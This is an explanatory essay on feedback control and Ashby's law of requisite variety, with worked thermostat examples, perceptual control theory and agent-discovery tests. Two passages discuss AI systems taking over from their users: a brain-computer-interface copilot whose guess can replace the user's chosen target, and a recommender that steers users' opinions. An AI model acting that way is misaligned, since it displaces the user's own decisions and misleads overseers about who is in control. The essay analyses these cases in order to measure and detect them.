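# Requisite variety and which part of a feedback loop can regulate it

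## What are the parts of a feedback loop, and what does each do?

In a feedback loop, the effects of an action travel back to whatever produced it and change what happens next. Room heating, aircraft autopilots and the reflexes that hold a body upright all work this way. Engineers usually call one part of the loop the controller and design it to hold some quantity steady. But every part of a loop affects the others, so the name does not show which part holds the quantity steady or who chose its value. Control engineering has worked on these questions longest. The English psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, added the law of requisite variety, which relates what a regulator can achieve to the range of responses available to it. Powers (1973) founded perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as the process by which organisms control what they perceive.

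A paralysed person can move a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands. Signals recorded without surgery are noisy, so some designs add an AI "copilot" that predicts what the person is reaching for and corrects the arm's movement. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (January 2026) describes one such system, built by Lee and colleagues. Their paralysed participant could not complete a task of picking up and placing objects without the copilot, but succeeded 93% of the time with it. Although the person is officially in charge, *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that when the AI layer dominates an arm's path, the task score can improve while the user's control declines. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the person or the copilot is keeping the arm on course, or which of them chose the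 target.

### Once round the loop

In a heated house, the room temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the feedback loop keeps near some value. A controlled variable need not be a single physical reading. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken gives the example of Romeo's distance from Juliet, which depends on where both of them stand. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the temperature away from that value if nothing counteracted it, such as cold weather. The notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* add opening doors and the number of people in the house.

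The householder turns a dial to the desired temperature, called the *reference* or setpoint. The gap between the reference and the measured temperature is the *error*. The thermostat is the *controller*. It senses the temperature, compares it with the reference and acts on the *plant*. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control-engineering textbook, includes both the house and its furnace in the plant.

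Most household thermostats switch the furnace fully on a little below the reference and off a little above it. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a thermostat that varies the heat smoothly. Suppose each kilowatt of heat keeps the house 4°C warmer than the air outside, the dial is set to 20°C, and the thermostat calls for 6 kilowatts per degree of error. The *gain*, which is how strongly a controller acts per unit of error, is then 6 kilowatts per degree.

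When it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 19.6°C. The error is then 0.4°C, so the furnace gives 2.4 kilowatts, just enough to keep the house 9.6°C warmer than the outdoor air. A cold front then lowers the outdoor temperature to 0°C. The house loses heat faster than the furnace supplies it, and the room cools. By the time the room reaches 19.4°C, the error has grown to 0.6°C and the furnace is giving 3.6 kilowatts, but that would hold the room at only 14.4°C, so the cooling continues. At 19.2°C the error is 0.8°C and the furnace gives 4.8 kilowatts, which is exactly enough to hold the room at that temperature. The cooling stops there, so a 10°C drop outdoors has lowered the room temperature by only 0.4°C.

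The textbook chapter does a similar sum for a car's cruise control. With the throttle fixed, a 1% slope slows the car from 65 to 60 miles per hour. A controller that opens the throttle by ten degrees for each mile per hour of error cuts the effect of the slope to about a twentieth of a mile per hour. In exchange, the car runs some 0.6 miles per hour slow even on the flat, because a controller of this simple type needs a little error to act on. (Engineers often cure this by setting the reference slightly high.)

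### Gain and authority

A higher gain shrinks the error, but it cannot make the furnace any bigger. *Authority* is the largest action that a controller is able to exert, whatever its gain, and in this house it is the heat of the furnace at full fire. Let that be 6 kilowatts. The room then settles at these temperatures:

| Thermostat | 10°C outside | 0°C outside | −10°C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
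| None: furnace fixed at 2.4 kW | 19.6°C | 9.6°C | −0.4°C |
| Gain of 1 kW per degree | 18.0°C | 16.0°C | 14.0°C |
| Gain of 6 kW per degree | 19.6°C | 19.2°C | 14.0°C |
| Gain of 60 kW per degree | 20.0°C | 19.9°C | 14.0°C |

On the coldest night, all three thermostats do equally badly because holding 20°C would take 7.5 kilowatts, which the furnace cannot produce at any gain setting. This is why the textbook chapter requires a furnace to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day, and to deliver it quickly.

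The middle column shows that raising the gain tenfold, from 6 to 60, barely changes the furnace's output, which goes from 4.8 kilowatts to about 5. The error, however, falls from 0.8°C to less than a tenth of a degree. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, makes this point about control systems in general. Doubling the gain roughly halves the error and leaves the action nearly unchanged, because the size of the action depends on the disturbance it has to cancel. A more sensitive controller therefore need not act much more. But designers can't raise the gain indefinitely. The textbook chapter notes that when the amplifier of a public-address system is turned up too far, the loop from loudspeaker to microphone begins to squeal.

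### Sensing the disturbance or sensing the error

The thermostat gets no warning of the cold front, so it acts only once the room has started to cool. Ashby contrasts two ways a regulator can get its information. A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches is reacting to the threat, and may escape before the cat attacks. A thermostat on a laboratory water-bath cannot react to a person bringing a cold flask to put in it, so it can act only after the water cools.

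Regulation by error can't be perfect. Ashby explains that the controller gets information about a disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the controlled variable. The better the controller suppresses that effect, the less information it gets, and if it held the variable perfectly constant, it would get none. Partial regulation is often good enough, though, because the controller can use the information from small errors to prevent large ones.

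A regulator can also sense the disturbance instead of its effect, which engineers call feedforward. An outdoor thermometer could tell the furnace to give 5 kilowatts when the outdoor air reached 0°C, and the room would stay at 20°C with no error. But if someone leaves a window ajar, each kilowatt might hold the house only 3.5°C above the outdoor air. The outdoor thermometer registers no change, so the furnace keeps giving 5 kilowatts and the room sinks to 17.5°C. A thermostat with a gain of 6 doesn't detect the open window either, but it responds to the cooling and holds the room at about 19.1°C.

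Powers stresses that a controller sensing the controlled variable itself doesn't need information about how many causes are affecting it. He thinks feedforward is occasionally useful but can never replace feedback. The textbook chapter, however, recommends feeding forward whatever advance information exists. Power stations, for instance, can use the known daily cycle of demand to raise steam before it is needed. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the power station feeds its forecast to an existing boiler controller rather than replacing it. They differ over how often usable warning is available, which surely varies from loop to loop.

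### Essential variables

For Ashby, the mouse survives the cat if it ends up in one of the states that count as a living mouse, whatever postures and temperatures it passes through on the way. The quantities that must stay within limits for the mouse to live, such as blood volume, are its *essential variables*. The same scheme covers machines. An automatic pilot has to keep yaw, pitch and roll within limits despite gusts, uneven engines and passengers moving about.

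The variable a feedback loop controls may not be the essential variable. Survival, or the purpose of the machine, determines what is essential, while the loop controls whatever its sensor measures. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a kitchen wall with the thermostat on the other side. Now, when dinner is baking on a cold day, the thermostat warms up, the furnace stays off and the author gets cold in the study. The same chapter includes a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which kept the reading down while the batch overheated.

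Good regulation is also hard to detect from its result. Ashby imagines choosing between two water-baths by comparing their temperature records for a day, and picks the one whose record shows no sign of the heat and cold that reached it. Similarly, someone in a properly air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like. A steady temperature is therefore poor evidence of who or what is keeping it steady, since the day may have been mild or the walls thick. To find out, an observer has to look at what each part did when a disturbance came.

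### Who compensates, and who sets the target

The thermostat, working through the furnace, cancels disturbances such as changes in the weather. It is the *effective regulator*, the part that in fact does most of the cancelling, whatever role anyone assigned to it. The householder, who turned the dial but did nothing about the weather, is the *reference-setter*, the part that sets the target the controlled variable ends up following.

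The reference-setter can be much weaker than the regulator and do much less. Powers describes a powered gun mount whose operator swings the barrel by turning a knob between two fingers. The motor counters every push on the barrel, so the barrel feels as rigid as if it were set in concrete, yet it still follows the knob. Wiener's *Cybernetics* describes a ship's steering engine that does the heavy work of bringing the rudder into line with the wheel, which a person turns to choose the rudder's position.

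Ashby drew the same distinction in different words. Ashby's "controller" decides on the target, so it is the reference-setter here. Ashby's "regulator", which an engineer would call the controller, must achieve that target despite disturbances. The two depend on each other. Whoever sets the target has complete control of the outcome if the regulator is perfect, but loses that control if the regulator fails. On the night when it is −10°C outside and the furnace is running at full power, the householder can still turn the dial from 20°C to 22°C, but the room will stay at 14°C.

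Ashby's book takes the goal as given from outside and covers only how to achieve it. It leaves open where the goal comes from, which can differ even between household thermostats. Powers mentions one in which a small computer lowers the reference from 68°F by day to 62°F at night. If the householder chose those figures, the householder still sets the reference, though indirectly. The textbook chapter describes newer models that detect whether anyone is at home and use the pattern to learn what the temperature should be. Such a device does the compensating and also chooses much of the target. The householder can presumably still overrule it, but otherwise the room follows a target that the device worked out.

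### Roles on paper

Designers and institutions label parts of a loop with words such as "controller" and "in charge", but the loop may not behave as the labels suggest. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C, and someone in the living room likes 21°C and feeds a wood stove whenever the room feels cool. The thermostat reads 21°C and never turns on the furnace. It is still the controller on the wiring diagram, but the effective regulator is now the person at the stove, who isn't on the diagram and who keeps the room at the temperature they like.

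The same two questions apply to the robotic arm. Its controlled variable is something like the distance between the gripper and the cup, and errors in reading the person's brain signals act as a disturbance. If the copilot makes most of the corrections, it is the effective regulator. This need not be a problem, since the gunner does not turn the gun by hand either. Who chooses the cup as the target is a separate question. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues on systems that range from direct neural control of a robot's movements to a mode in which the user specifies only the goal. A person who chooses the cup and leaves the reaching to the machine sets the goal, as the householder does. But when the software has to infer from a weak signal that the person wants the cup, its guess may become the target that the arm follows.

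A success rate cannot distinguish these cases unless the test also establishes what the user wanted, so *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* recommends measuring how closely the assisted movement matches the user's intention and how long a correction takes.

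## If every part affects every other, what makes one of them the controller?

The parts of a feedback loop affect each other. A thermostat heats the room, and the room's temperature switches the thermostat on and off. Some cyberneticians have concluded from this that no part of a loop controls the rest, in which case there would be little point in asking which part is the effective regulator.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, wrote that no part of an interacting system can have "unilateral control" over the others. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a device that senses the engine's speed and adjusts the fuel supply or a brake. The governor's action depends on the engine's speed, which depends on the governor's earlier action, because a correction takes time to travel round the loop. Whether the engine settles, oscillates or runs away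 depends on that delay and on the combined effect of all the parts, and the governor can't change either of them. Bateson thought the same limits applied to a human governor in a social system.

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982) that which part is the controller "depends on a point of view". The warmth of the room makes the thermostat switch, and the heating produces much of that warmth, so the heating partly controls the thermostat. In a later article, *Second Order Cybernetics*, Glanville described controller and controlled as roles that an observer assigns. On this account, people call the switch the controller out of a habit, borrowed from physics, of seeing the part that uses little energy as controlling the part that uses a lot. Glanville's column *A (Cybernetic) Musing* places control between the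 parts and concludes that the whole system is the thermostat.

Bateson's claim is correct, since a thermostat can't hold a room at 20°C if the furnace is too small. But Glanville's conclusion doesn't follow, because two parts can affect each other in very different ways. When the outdoor temperature fell by 10°C in the earlier example, the furnace doubled its output from 2.4 to 4.8 kilowatts, while the room cooled by only 0.4°C. The loop kept the room's temperature nearly steady by varying the furnace's output with the weather.

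### Where the asymmetry lies

In perceptual control theory, the controller is the part with a reference. Powers (1978) argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that control systems act to keep what they sense matched to a reference. The thermostat does this, while the room responds to the thermostat but has no reference to compare anything with.

Powers, Abbott and colleagues, in *Perceptual Control Theory* (2011), set out the loop in four equations, which hold once it has settled:

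- The sensor turns the controlled variable *q* into a perception: *p* = *Ki* × *q*.
- The controller subtracts the perception from the reference to get the error: *e* = *r* − *p*.
- The error drives the output: *o* = *Ko* × *e*.
- The output and the disturbance *d* together determine the controlled variable: *q* = *Kf* × *o* + *Kd* × *d*.

Each *K* is a constant that converts one quantity into another. In the house, *Ki* is 1 because the thermostat reads the temperature correctly. *Ko* is the gain of 6 kilowatts per degree, and *Kf* is the 4°C of warmth that each kilowatt provides. The disturbance is the outdoor temperature, and its *Kd* is 1.

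Substituting each equation into the next gives *p* = *KiKoKf* × (*r* − *p*) + *KiKd* × *d*. The product *KiKoKf* is the *loop gain*, *G*, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself after one trip round the loop. Collecting the terms in *p* and dividing by 1 + *G* gives:

*p* = [*G* / (1 + *G*)] × *r* + [*KiKd* / (1 + *G*)] × *d*

The loop gain of the house is 1 × 6 × 4 = 24, so the room settles at 0.96 times the dial setting plus 0.04 times the outdoor temperature. Other gains divide the influence differently:

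| Thermostat's gain (kW per degree) | Loop gain | Effect on the room of 1°C on the dial | Effect on the room of 1°C outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1°C |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8°C | 0.2°C |
| 6 | 24 | 0.96°C | 0.04°C |
| 60 | 240 | 0.996°C | 0.004°C |

As the loop gain rises, the room temperature comes to match the dial setting almost exactly, whatever the weather. Without feedback, the temperature changes with the weather and the dial has no effect. The top row also applies on a night so cold that the furnace is already running at full power, because a bigger error then brings no extra heat and the loop gain is effectively zero.

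The loop gain depends partly on the walls and windows, through *Kf*, so Bateson was right that the governor doesn't determine how the whole loop behaves. The thermostat is the controller because the reference enters the loop there. The room doesn't keep any variable near a reference, so it isn't the controller.

The reference is easy to overlook. A high-gain controller's output depends mostly on the disturbance it has to cancel, so to someone who recorded only the weather and the furnace, the weather would seem to drive the furnace. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion, and think it explains how psychologists could mistake control systems for devices that turn stimuli into responses for so long.

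A reference can come from inside or outside the controller. Powers explains that engineers draw it as an input because people need to operate the machines they build. A householder, for example, sets a thermostat's reference by turning its dial. In an organism the reference arises internally, and outsiders can't set it directly. Powers gives the example of a laboratory participant asked to keep a cursor on a mark. The participant could just as easily hold the cursor a little to one side, as a pilot who wants to lose height may keep the artificial horizon above its centre mark. The experimenter would see an error where the participant had none, and could only stop the experiment and persuade the participant to adopt a different target.

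### A minute of tracking

Powers and colleagues show such a loop in a person. A participant used a mouse to follow a moving target on a screen for one minute. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between mouse and target was 10% of the target's range. A program then adjusted a model of the control loop to fit the mouse movements as closely as possible. The model's movements differed from the participant's by 3.6% of the range, less than half the participant's tracking error, so the model must have reproduced some of the participant's mistakes.

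The best fit usually includes a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and acting. With the delay set to zero, the mismatch rose to 6%, which Powers and colleagues take as evidence that the delay is real. The result comes from a single demonstration run, and the program tuned the model to the same minute of tracking used to test it. It shows that a loop with a reference and a delay can describe a person's tracking closely, but it doesn't rule out other models.

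Another of their demonstrations shows why correlations are a poor guide to control. A ball on the screen drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, each under a separate disturbance. The mouse affects all three equally, and the participant picks one to hold steady. The mouse movements correlate best with the two features the participant is not controlling, because the controlled feature hardly varies. An observer who looked for the strongest correlation would choose the wrong feature, but the program, which has the disturbance values, almost always picks the right one.

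### The test for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theorists instead use a procedure that they call the test for the controlled variable. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, describes it without assuming anything about what is inside the system. Here it is with the thermostat, when it is 0°C outside and the room has settled at 19.2°C:

1. Guess a variable. It has to be a quantity, because nobody controls "a car", only its speed, position or cleanliness. The guess here is the temperature of the room.
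2. Disturb the variable, and work out what would happen if nothing opposed the disturbance. A portable heater of 1 kilowatt should warm the room by 4°C.
3. Compare the actual effect with the prediction. Powers looks for an effect at least ten times smaller. The room warms by 0.16°C.
4. Find what cancelled the rest. The furnace has cut its output from 4.8 to 3.84 kilowatts.
5. Stop that part from sensing the variable, and repeat the disturbance. With the thermostat's sensor in a box kept at 19.2°C, the furnace stays at 4.8 kilowatts and the heater warms the room by the full 4°C.

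If the opposition had continued after the last step, Powers would conclude that the guess was wrong. The test also identifies the reference, the state that the controller's actions always push the variable towards. In this house it is 20°C, although the room never quite reaches that temperature.

Running the test in the other direction answers Glanville. Suppose the room controls the thermostat by keeping the furnace's output steady. This hypothesis fails because a cold day doubles that output. But the test's result depends on which disturbance is chosen. If a partly blocked burner gave a fifth less heat for each degree of error, the room would cool slightly, the error would grow and the furnace would end up giving 4.75 kilowatts, almost the same as before. A tester who tried only blocked burners would wrongly conclude that something was controlling the furnace's output, when the output stays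 steady as a by-product of controlling the room's temperature.

A test for control also needs a disturbance that lasts, because a controller such as a thermostat opposes the disturbance while it is still there. A weight hanging from a spring returns to its place after a tap, but Marken pointed out, in the comments under Wilson's *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), that a steady pull moves the weight by the full amount that physics predicts. The weight goes back only when the pull stops.

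The weakest step is probably the first. Wilson, a psychologist of the rival ecological school, accepts that behaviour depends on closed-loop control, but objects that the theory gives no guidance on what information a person uses. Wilson's example is Marken's model of people moving both hands rhythmically. At higher speeds, people moving their hands in opposite phase tend to slip into moving them symmetrically, and the model doesn't reproduce this. Wilson thinks this is because the model controls the wrong variables. Marken replied that the purpose of the theory's research is to discover the right ones.

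The test can reject a bad guess, but someone still has to think of a good one, which may sound unlikely. Powers and colleagues describe a 1983 study of the idea that beavers build dams partly to silence running water. When the researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the speaker.

### A person with an assistant

The same steps would work on the robotic arm that a paralysed person shares with an AI copilot. The experimenter guesses that the pair controls the distance between the gripper and a cup. During a reach, the experimenter slides the cup 10 centimetres sideways, which would make the gripper miss by 10 centimetres if nothing responded. Suppose it misses by less than one centimetre. The experimenter then repeats the trial twice, once with the cup hidden from the person but visible to the copilot's camera, and once with the camera covered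 and the person able to see the cup.

If the arm misses only when the camera is covered, the copilot is compensating. If it misses only when the person can't see, the person is. If it misses in both conditions, the correction needs both of them, perhaps because the person notices the shift and the copilot turns a noisy command into a clean movement. If the arm reaches the cup in both conditions, either of them can make the correction alone.

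Unlike boxing in a thermostat's sensor, blocking a person's view may cause the other part to change its behaviour. A person who loses the copilot's help will probably try harder, and some copilots may take over more of the movement when the person's commands become vague. The blocked trials therefore show what each part *can* do, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Introducing small disturbances during normal use and logging what each part contributes would come closer to showing that.

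The experimenter would still need to find out who chose the cup, and could do so by asking the person to switch to a glass next to it. If the arm goes to the glass, the person is still setting the reference. If it continues to the cup, the copilot's earlier guess has become the reference, and the copilot will counteract every nudge away from the cup.

### Would it change its policy?

Sliding the cup leaves the effects of each command unchanged. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that changes those effects. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a part observes to what it does.

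Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the mouse slips on ice a quarter of the time and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so heading right gives the mouse a 70% chance of finding it, and heading left gives a 30% chance. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, it should head left to end up on the right. A mouse that learns to do this has changed its policy because its actions have new effects, and so it is an agent.

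Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse does adapt to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, as long as its choices affect whether it gets any. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies both the decisions in a system and the goals those decisions serve.

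A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still increases the output whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. In the loop equations, *Kf* is now negative, so the controller adds to the error. Kenton and colleagues note that designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, the same way. The training process adapts to changed consequences, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its developers have frozen it.

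The two tests give different results for the thermostat because the test for the controlled variable changes *d*, while the test in *Discovering Agents* changes how actions take effect, including *Kf*. High gain lets the thermostat keep compensating after a moderate change in *Kf*, such as one caused by an open window, but not after a change of sign. The first test therefore identifies the part that compensates, and the second identifies any part that can change how the compensation works.

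For a person steering without help, the two tests should give the same result. If the steering suddenly worked backwards, the person would lose control for a while and then, with practice, learn to push the other way. The tests may give different results for the robotic arm. If a fault reversed the arm's left and right, a copilot with a frozen policy would drive the gripper away from the cup, while the person could notice the reversal and try to correct for it. The copilot could then be the effective regulator in normal use even though only the person, or the copilot's developers, could change its policy. A copilot that kept learning from its failures would pass both tests.

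The test can also reveal an influence that is missing from a system's diagram. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender system that aims for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of each user's original opinions. Its proposers saw no incentive for the system to change anyone's opinions, because it isn't rewarded for actual clicks. But developers commonly build such a model from past users' clicks, so if people began to react differently to what they saw, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way.

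Part of Glanville's point still holds. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a learning system has one component that chooses actions and another that scores them. The system counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model, and they regard both descriptions as accurate. A person and an assistant might likewise count as one agent or two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on their work, criticises their algorithm for relying on special "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary ones behave, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. An example with the same causal structure as the mouse's contains an agent only if the modeller includes these variables. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than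 usable in practice.

So the observer chooses the variables and the level of detail. But once the observer has chosen to look at the room's temperature, whether the heater warms the room by 4°C or 0.16°C doesn't depend on point of view.

### Two parts defending the same value

Both tests can go wrong when two parts defend the same value. If the house has two thermostats, each with its own furnace, a gain of 6 and a dial set to 20°C, the portable heater warms the room by only 0.08°C. If the tester boxes in either sensor, the other thermostat still limits the rise to 0.16°C. By Powers's rule, this continued opposition would mean that the tester had guessed the wrong variable, but the guess was right and the opposition came from a second controller. The full 4°C rise appears only when the tester boxes in both sensors at once, so anyone who suspects more than one controller has to block them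 separately and then together.

Blocking can also hide how unequal the two are. Thermostats with the same target share the correction in proportion to their gains, as long as neither furnace reaches its limit. If one had a gain of 60 and the other a gain of 6, the stronger would make ten-elevenths of the correction. Yet with the stronger one blocked, the weaker would still hold the rise to 0.16°C, and a tester might conclude that the stronger one hardly mattered. The tester has to measure each part's contribution while both are working.

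The procedure in *Discovering Agents* has a different problem with the same situation. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to serve a person's preferences but must infer them from the person's actions. The procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, and the person and the robot share a single goal, so it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error and hope that later work will correct it.

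Both tests struggle when the two parts have the same target, because the outcome doesn't reveal whose target the system is following. This is a problem for testing assistants, since a good assistant is supposed to want what its user wants. An experimenter has to make the targets differ, by turning one of the dials or by asking the person to want something else, and the two parts may then start to work against each other.

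## What does the law of requisite variety prove, and what does it leave open?

Disturbing a loop and recording how each part responds can show which part compensates. Ashby's law of requisite variety can sometimes rule a part out without an experiment, by comparing the *variety* of the disturbances with the variety of the part's responses. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions, or the base-2 logarithm of that number.

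Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness. To get twenty equally sharp and well-exposed negatives, the photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby admits that the law is hardly worth stating in a case this simple. It becomes useful in larger systems, where nobody can see at a glance whether there are enough responses for all the disturbances.

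### A game on a table

Ashby derives the law from a two-player game played on a table of letters. One player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees that choice and picks a column, which stands for the regulator's response. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome.

The same game works with the heated house. Suppose the heater has only three settings, and each kilowatt again keeps the house 4°C warmer than the air outside. In six kinds of weather, the room settles at these temperatures:

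| Outdoors | 1 kW | 2 kW | 3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4°C | 0°C | 4°C | **8°C** |
| 0°C | 4°C | **8°C** | 12°C |
| 4°C | **8°C** | 12°C | 16°C |
| 8°C | 12°C | 16°C | **20°C** |
| 12°C | 16°C | **20°C** | 24°C |
| 16°C | **20°C** | 24°C | 28°C |

No column contains the same temperature twice, which the law requires. This means that if the heater stayed at one setting, every change in the weather would change the room's temperature.

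Any rule for running the heater picks one entry from each row. Each temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns, so a rule can pick it in at most three rows. Any rule therefore produces at least two different temperatures across the six rows. The bold entries show a rule that produces exactly two, 8°C and 20°C.

The same argument works for a table of any size. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and no column repeats an outcome, at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain. A regulator that never changes its response leaves the outcome as varied as the disturbances. Using more responses can reduce that variety, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety". Two responses can at best halve it, and three can at best cut it to a third. To hold the outcome at a single value, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

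The proof concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table, so no new device could overturn it. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. The law applies equally to a thermostat, a person and a computer program.

### When the walls do the work

In practice, a column often repeats an outcome. Suppose the house had such massive walls that nights at −4°C and 0°C left the room at the same temperature, and the same was true within each of the other two pairs of neighbouring rows. A temperature could then appear twice in each of the three columns and cover up to six rows, so the law would no longer prevent three settings from holding the room at one temperature. Ashby's extended version of the law allows for this passive *buffering*. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *D*/(*kR*).

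Animals use both kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell reduces many different bites and blows to the same negligible effect on the flesh inside, while a fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with a suitable parry.

One response can also work for several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler has only whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar and doesn't know which of three guests is coming. The first drinks sherry or wine, the second gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. Gin and sherry are enough, because sherry suits both the first and third guests. The variety a regulator needs therefore depends on the number of disturbances that need *different* responses, which may be far smaller than the number of possible disturbances.

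In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn warn against a popular version of the law that overlooks buffering and requires a controller always to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that has only two actions, moving more and moving less, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. They still advise maximising a system's internal variety to prepare it for whatever may happen. The law alone doesn't justify that advice, because extra responses are useless if they fit no disturbance or if the regulator can't tell when to use them.

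### Counting in bits

With base-2 logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction and the unit is the bit. Six kinds of weather have a variety of 2.58 bits and three heater settings have 1.58 bits, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two temperatures.

Counting possibilities gives a rare storm the same weight as a shower. *Entropy*, written *H*, takes account of how likely each possibility is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the possibilities, where *p* is the probability of each. For *n* equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, and it is lower when some are more likely than others.

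Let *D*, *R* and *E* now stand for the disturbance, the response and the outcome. *H*(*D*|*R*) is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains, on average, for someone who knows the response. The condition on the columns becomes *H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*), so that for any given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The law then follows in a line:

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) + *H*(*R*|*D*)

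The first step holds because knowing the response can't, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. The second is the condition on the columns. The last comes from working out the joint uncertainty about *D* and *R* in two ways, as *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) and as *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D*|*R*). Leaving out the middle terms gives Ashby's entropy form of the law:

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) + *H*(*R*|*D*)

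The term *H*(*R*|*D*) measures how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the disturbance. It is zero for a regulator that always answers the same disturbance in the same way. The difference *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*D*) is the *mutual information* *I*(*R*;*D*), the number of bits that the response reveals about the disturbance. A shorter way to write the law is therefore:

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *I*(*R*;*D*)

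In this form of the law, varied responses help only if they depend on the disturbance. A heater that switched between its settings at random would have varied responses, but it would not reduce the variety in the room's temperature.

### A regulator that senses too little

Suppose a gust leaves an aerial pointing in one of eight compass directions, all equally likely, so that the disturbance carries 3 bits. A motor can turn the aerial through any multiple of 45°, which gives it eight possible responses, and for each direction one of them brings the aerial back to north. But the sensor reports only which half of the compass the aerial is in, either from north clockwise to south-east or from south clockwise to north-west.

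The sensor supplies 1 bit, so by the law at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The motor achieves this minimum if it does nothing in the first case and makes a half-turn in the second. The aerial then ends up pointing north, north-east, east or south-east, each a quarter of the time.

Using more of the motor's responses doesn't help. If the motor chose at random among the four turns that might be right, the aerial would still reach north a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it would point in one of six other directions, and the entropy would rise to about 2.7 bits.

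Limits on sensing and limits on the responses have the same effect:

| What the sensor distinguishes | Turns available to the motor | Most bits it can remove | Fewest directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Which half | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Which quarter | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| The exact direction | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| The exact direction | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The exact direction | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A regulator can't remove more bits than it senses, or more than its range of responses can express. Both limits apply in another of Ashby's exercises, where a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together bring in 576,000 bits a day, and the general can dictate orders at 360,000 bits a day. Complete regulation would take 10 million bits a day, so both the reports and the orders fall far short, unless most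 of the enemy's manoeuvres call for the same reply.

This also explains why the higher animals have sensitive skins and a curiosity that brings them more variety than they immediately need, which Ashby thought might look paradoxical if regulation means keeping variety out. Variety is dangerous only when it reaches the essential variables, such as blood volume. When it reaches the regulator, it is information that the animal can use to keep other variety from reaching those variables.

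In the table game, the regulator receives the disturbance before it responds. A thermostat detects the disturbance later, through the error. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a cow that regulates its temperature in both ways. Its brain increases heat production if the blood cools, but its skin senses cold air first, so the cow normally starts warming itself before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error always remains. But that comparison assumes a sensor for every cause, which the earlier example lacked because the outdoor thermometer could not detect the open window.

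### Shannon's correction channel

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had already proved a closely related result, known as Theorem 10. It concerns a message sent over a noisy line. An observer who sees both the original and the garbled copy sends corrections over a second line, and the theorem gives the capacity that the second line needs.

If noise flips one binary digit in a hundred at random, about ten digits in every thousand will be wrong. The observer has to convey which ones, and this takes at least 81 bits per thousand digits. If the second line carries less than that, some errors must remain.

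In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby recalls that he noticed the law's connection to Shannon's work only after finding the law. Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance, the correction line to the regulator, and the message to the steady outcome, which carries no information because it never changes. On this view, a thermostat corrects a message that should always read 20°C.

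### What feedback adds

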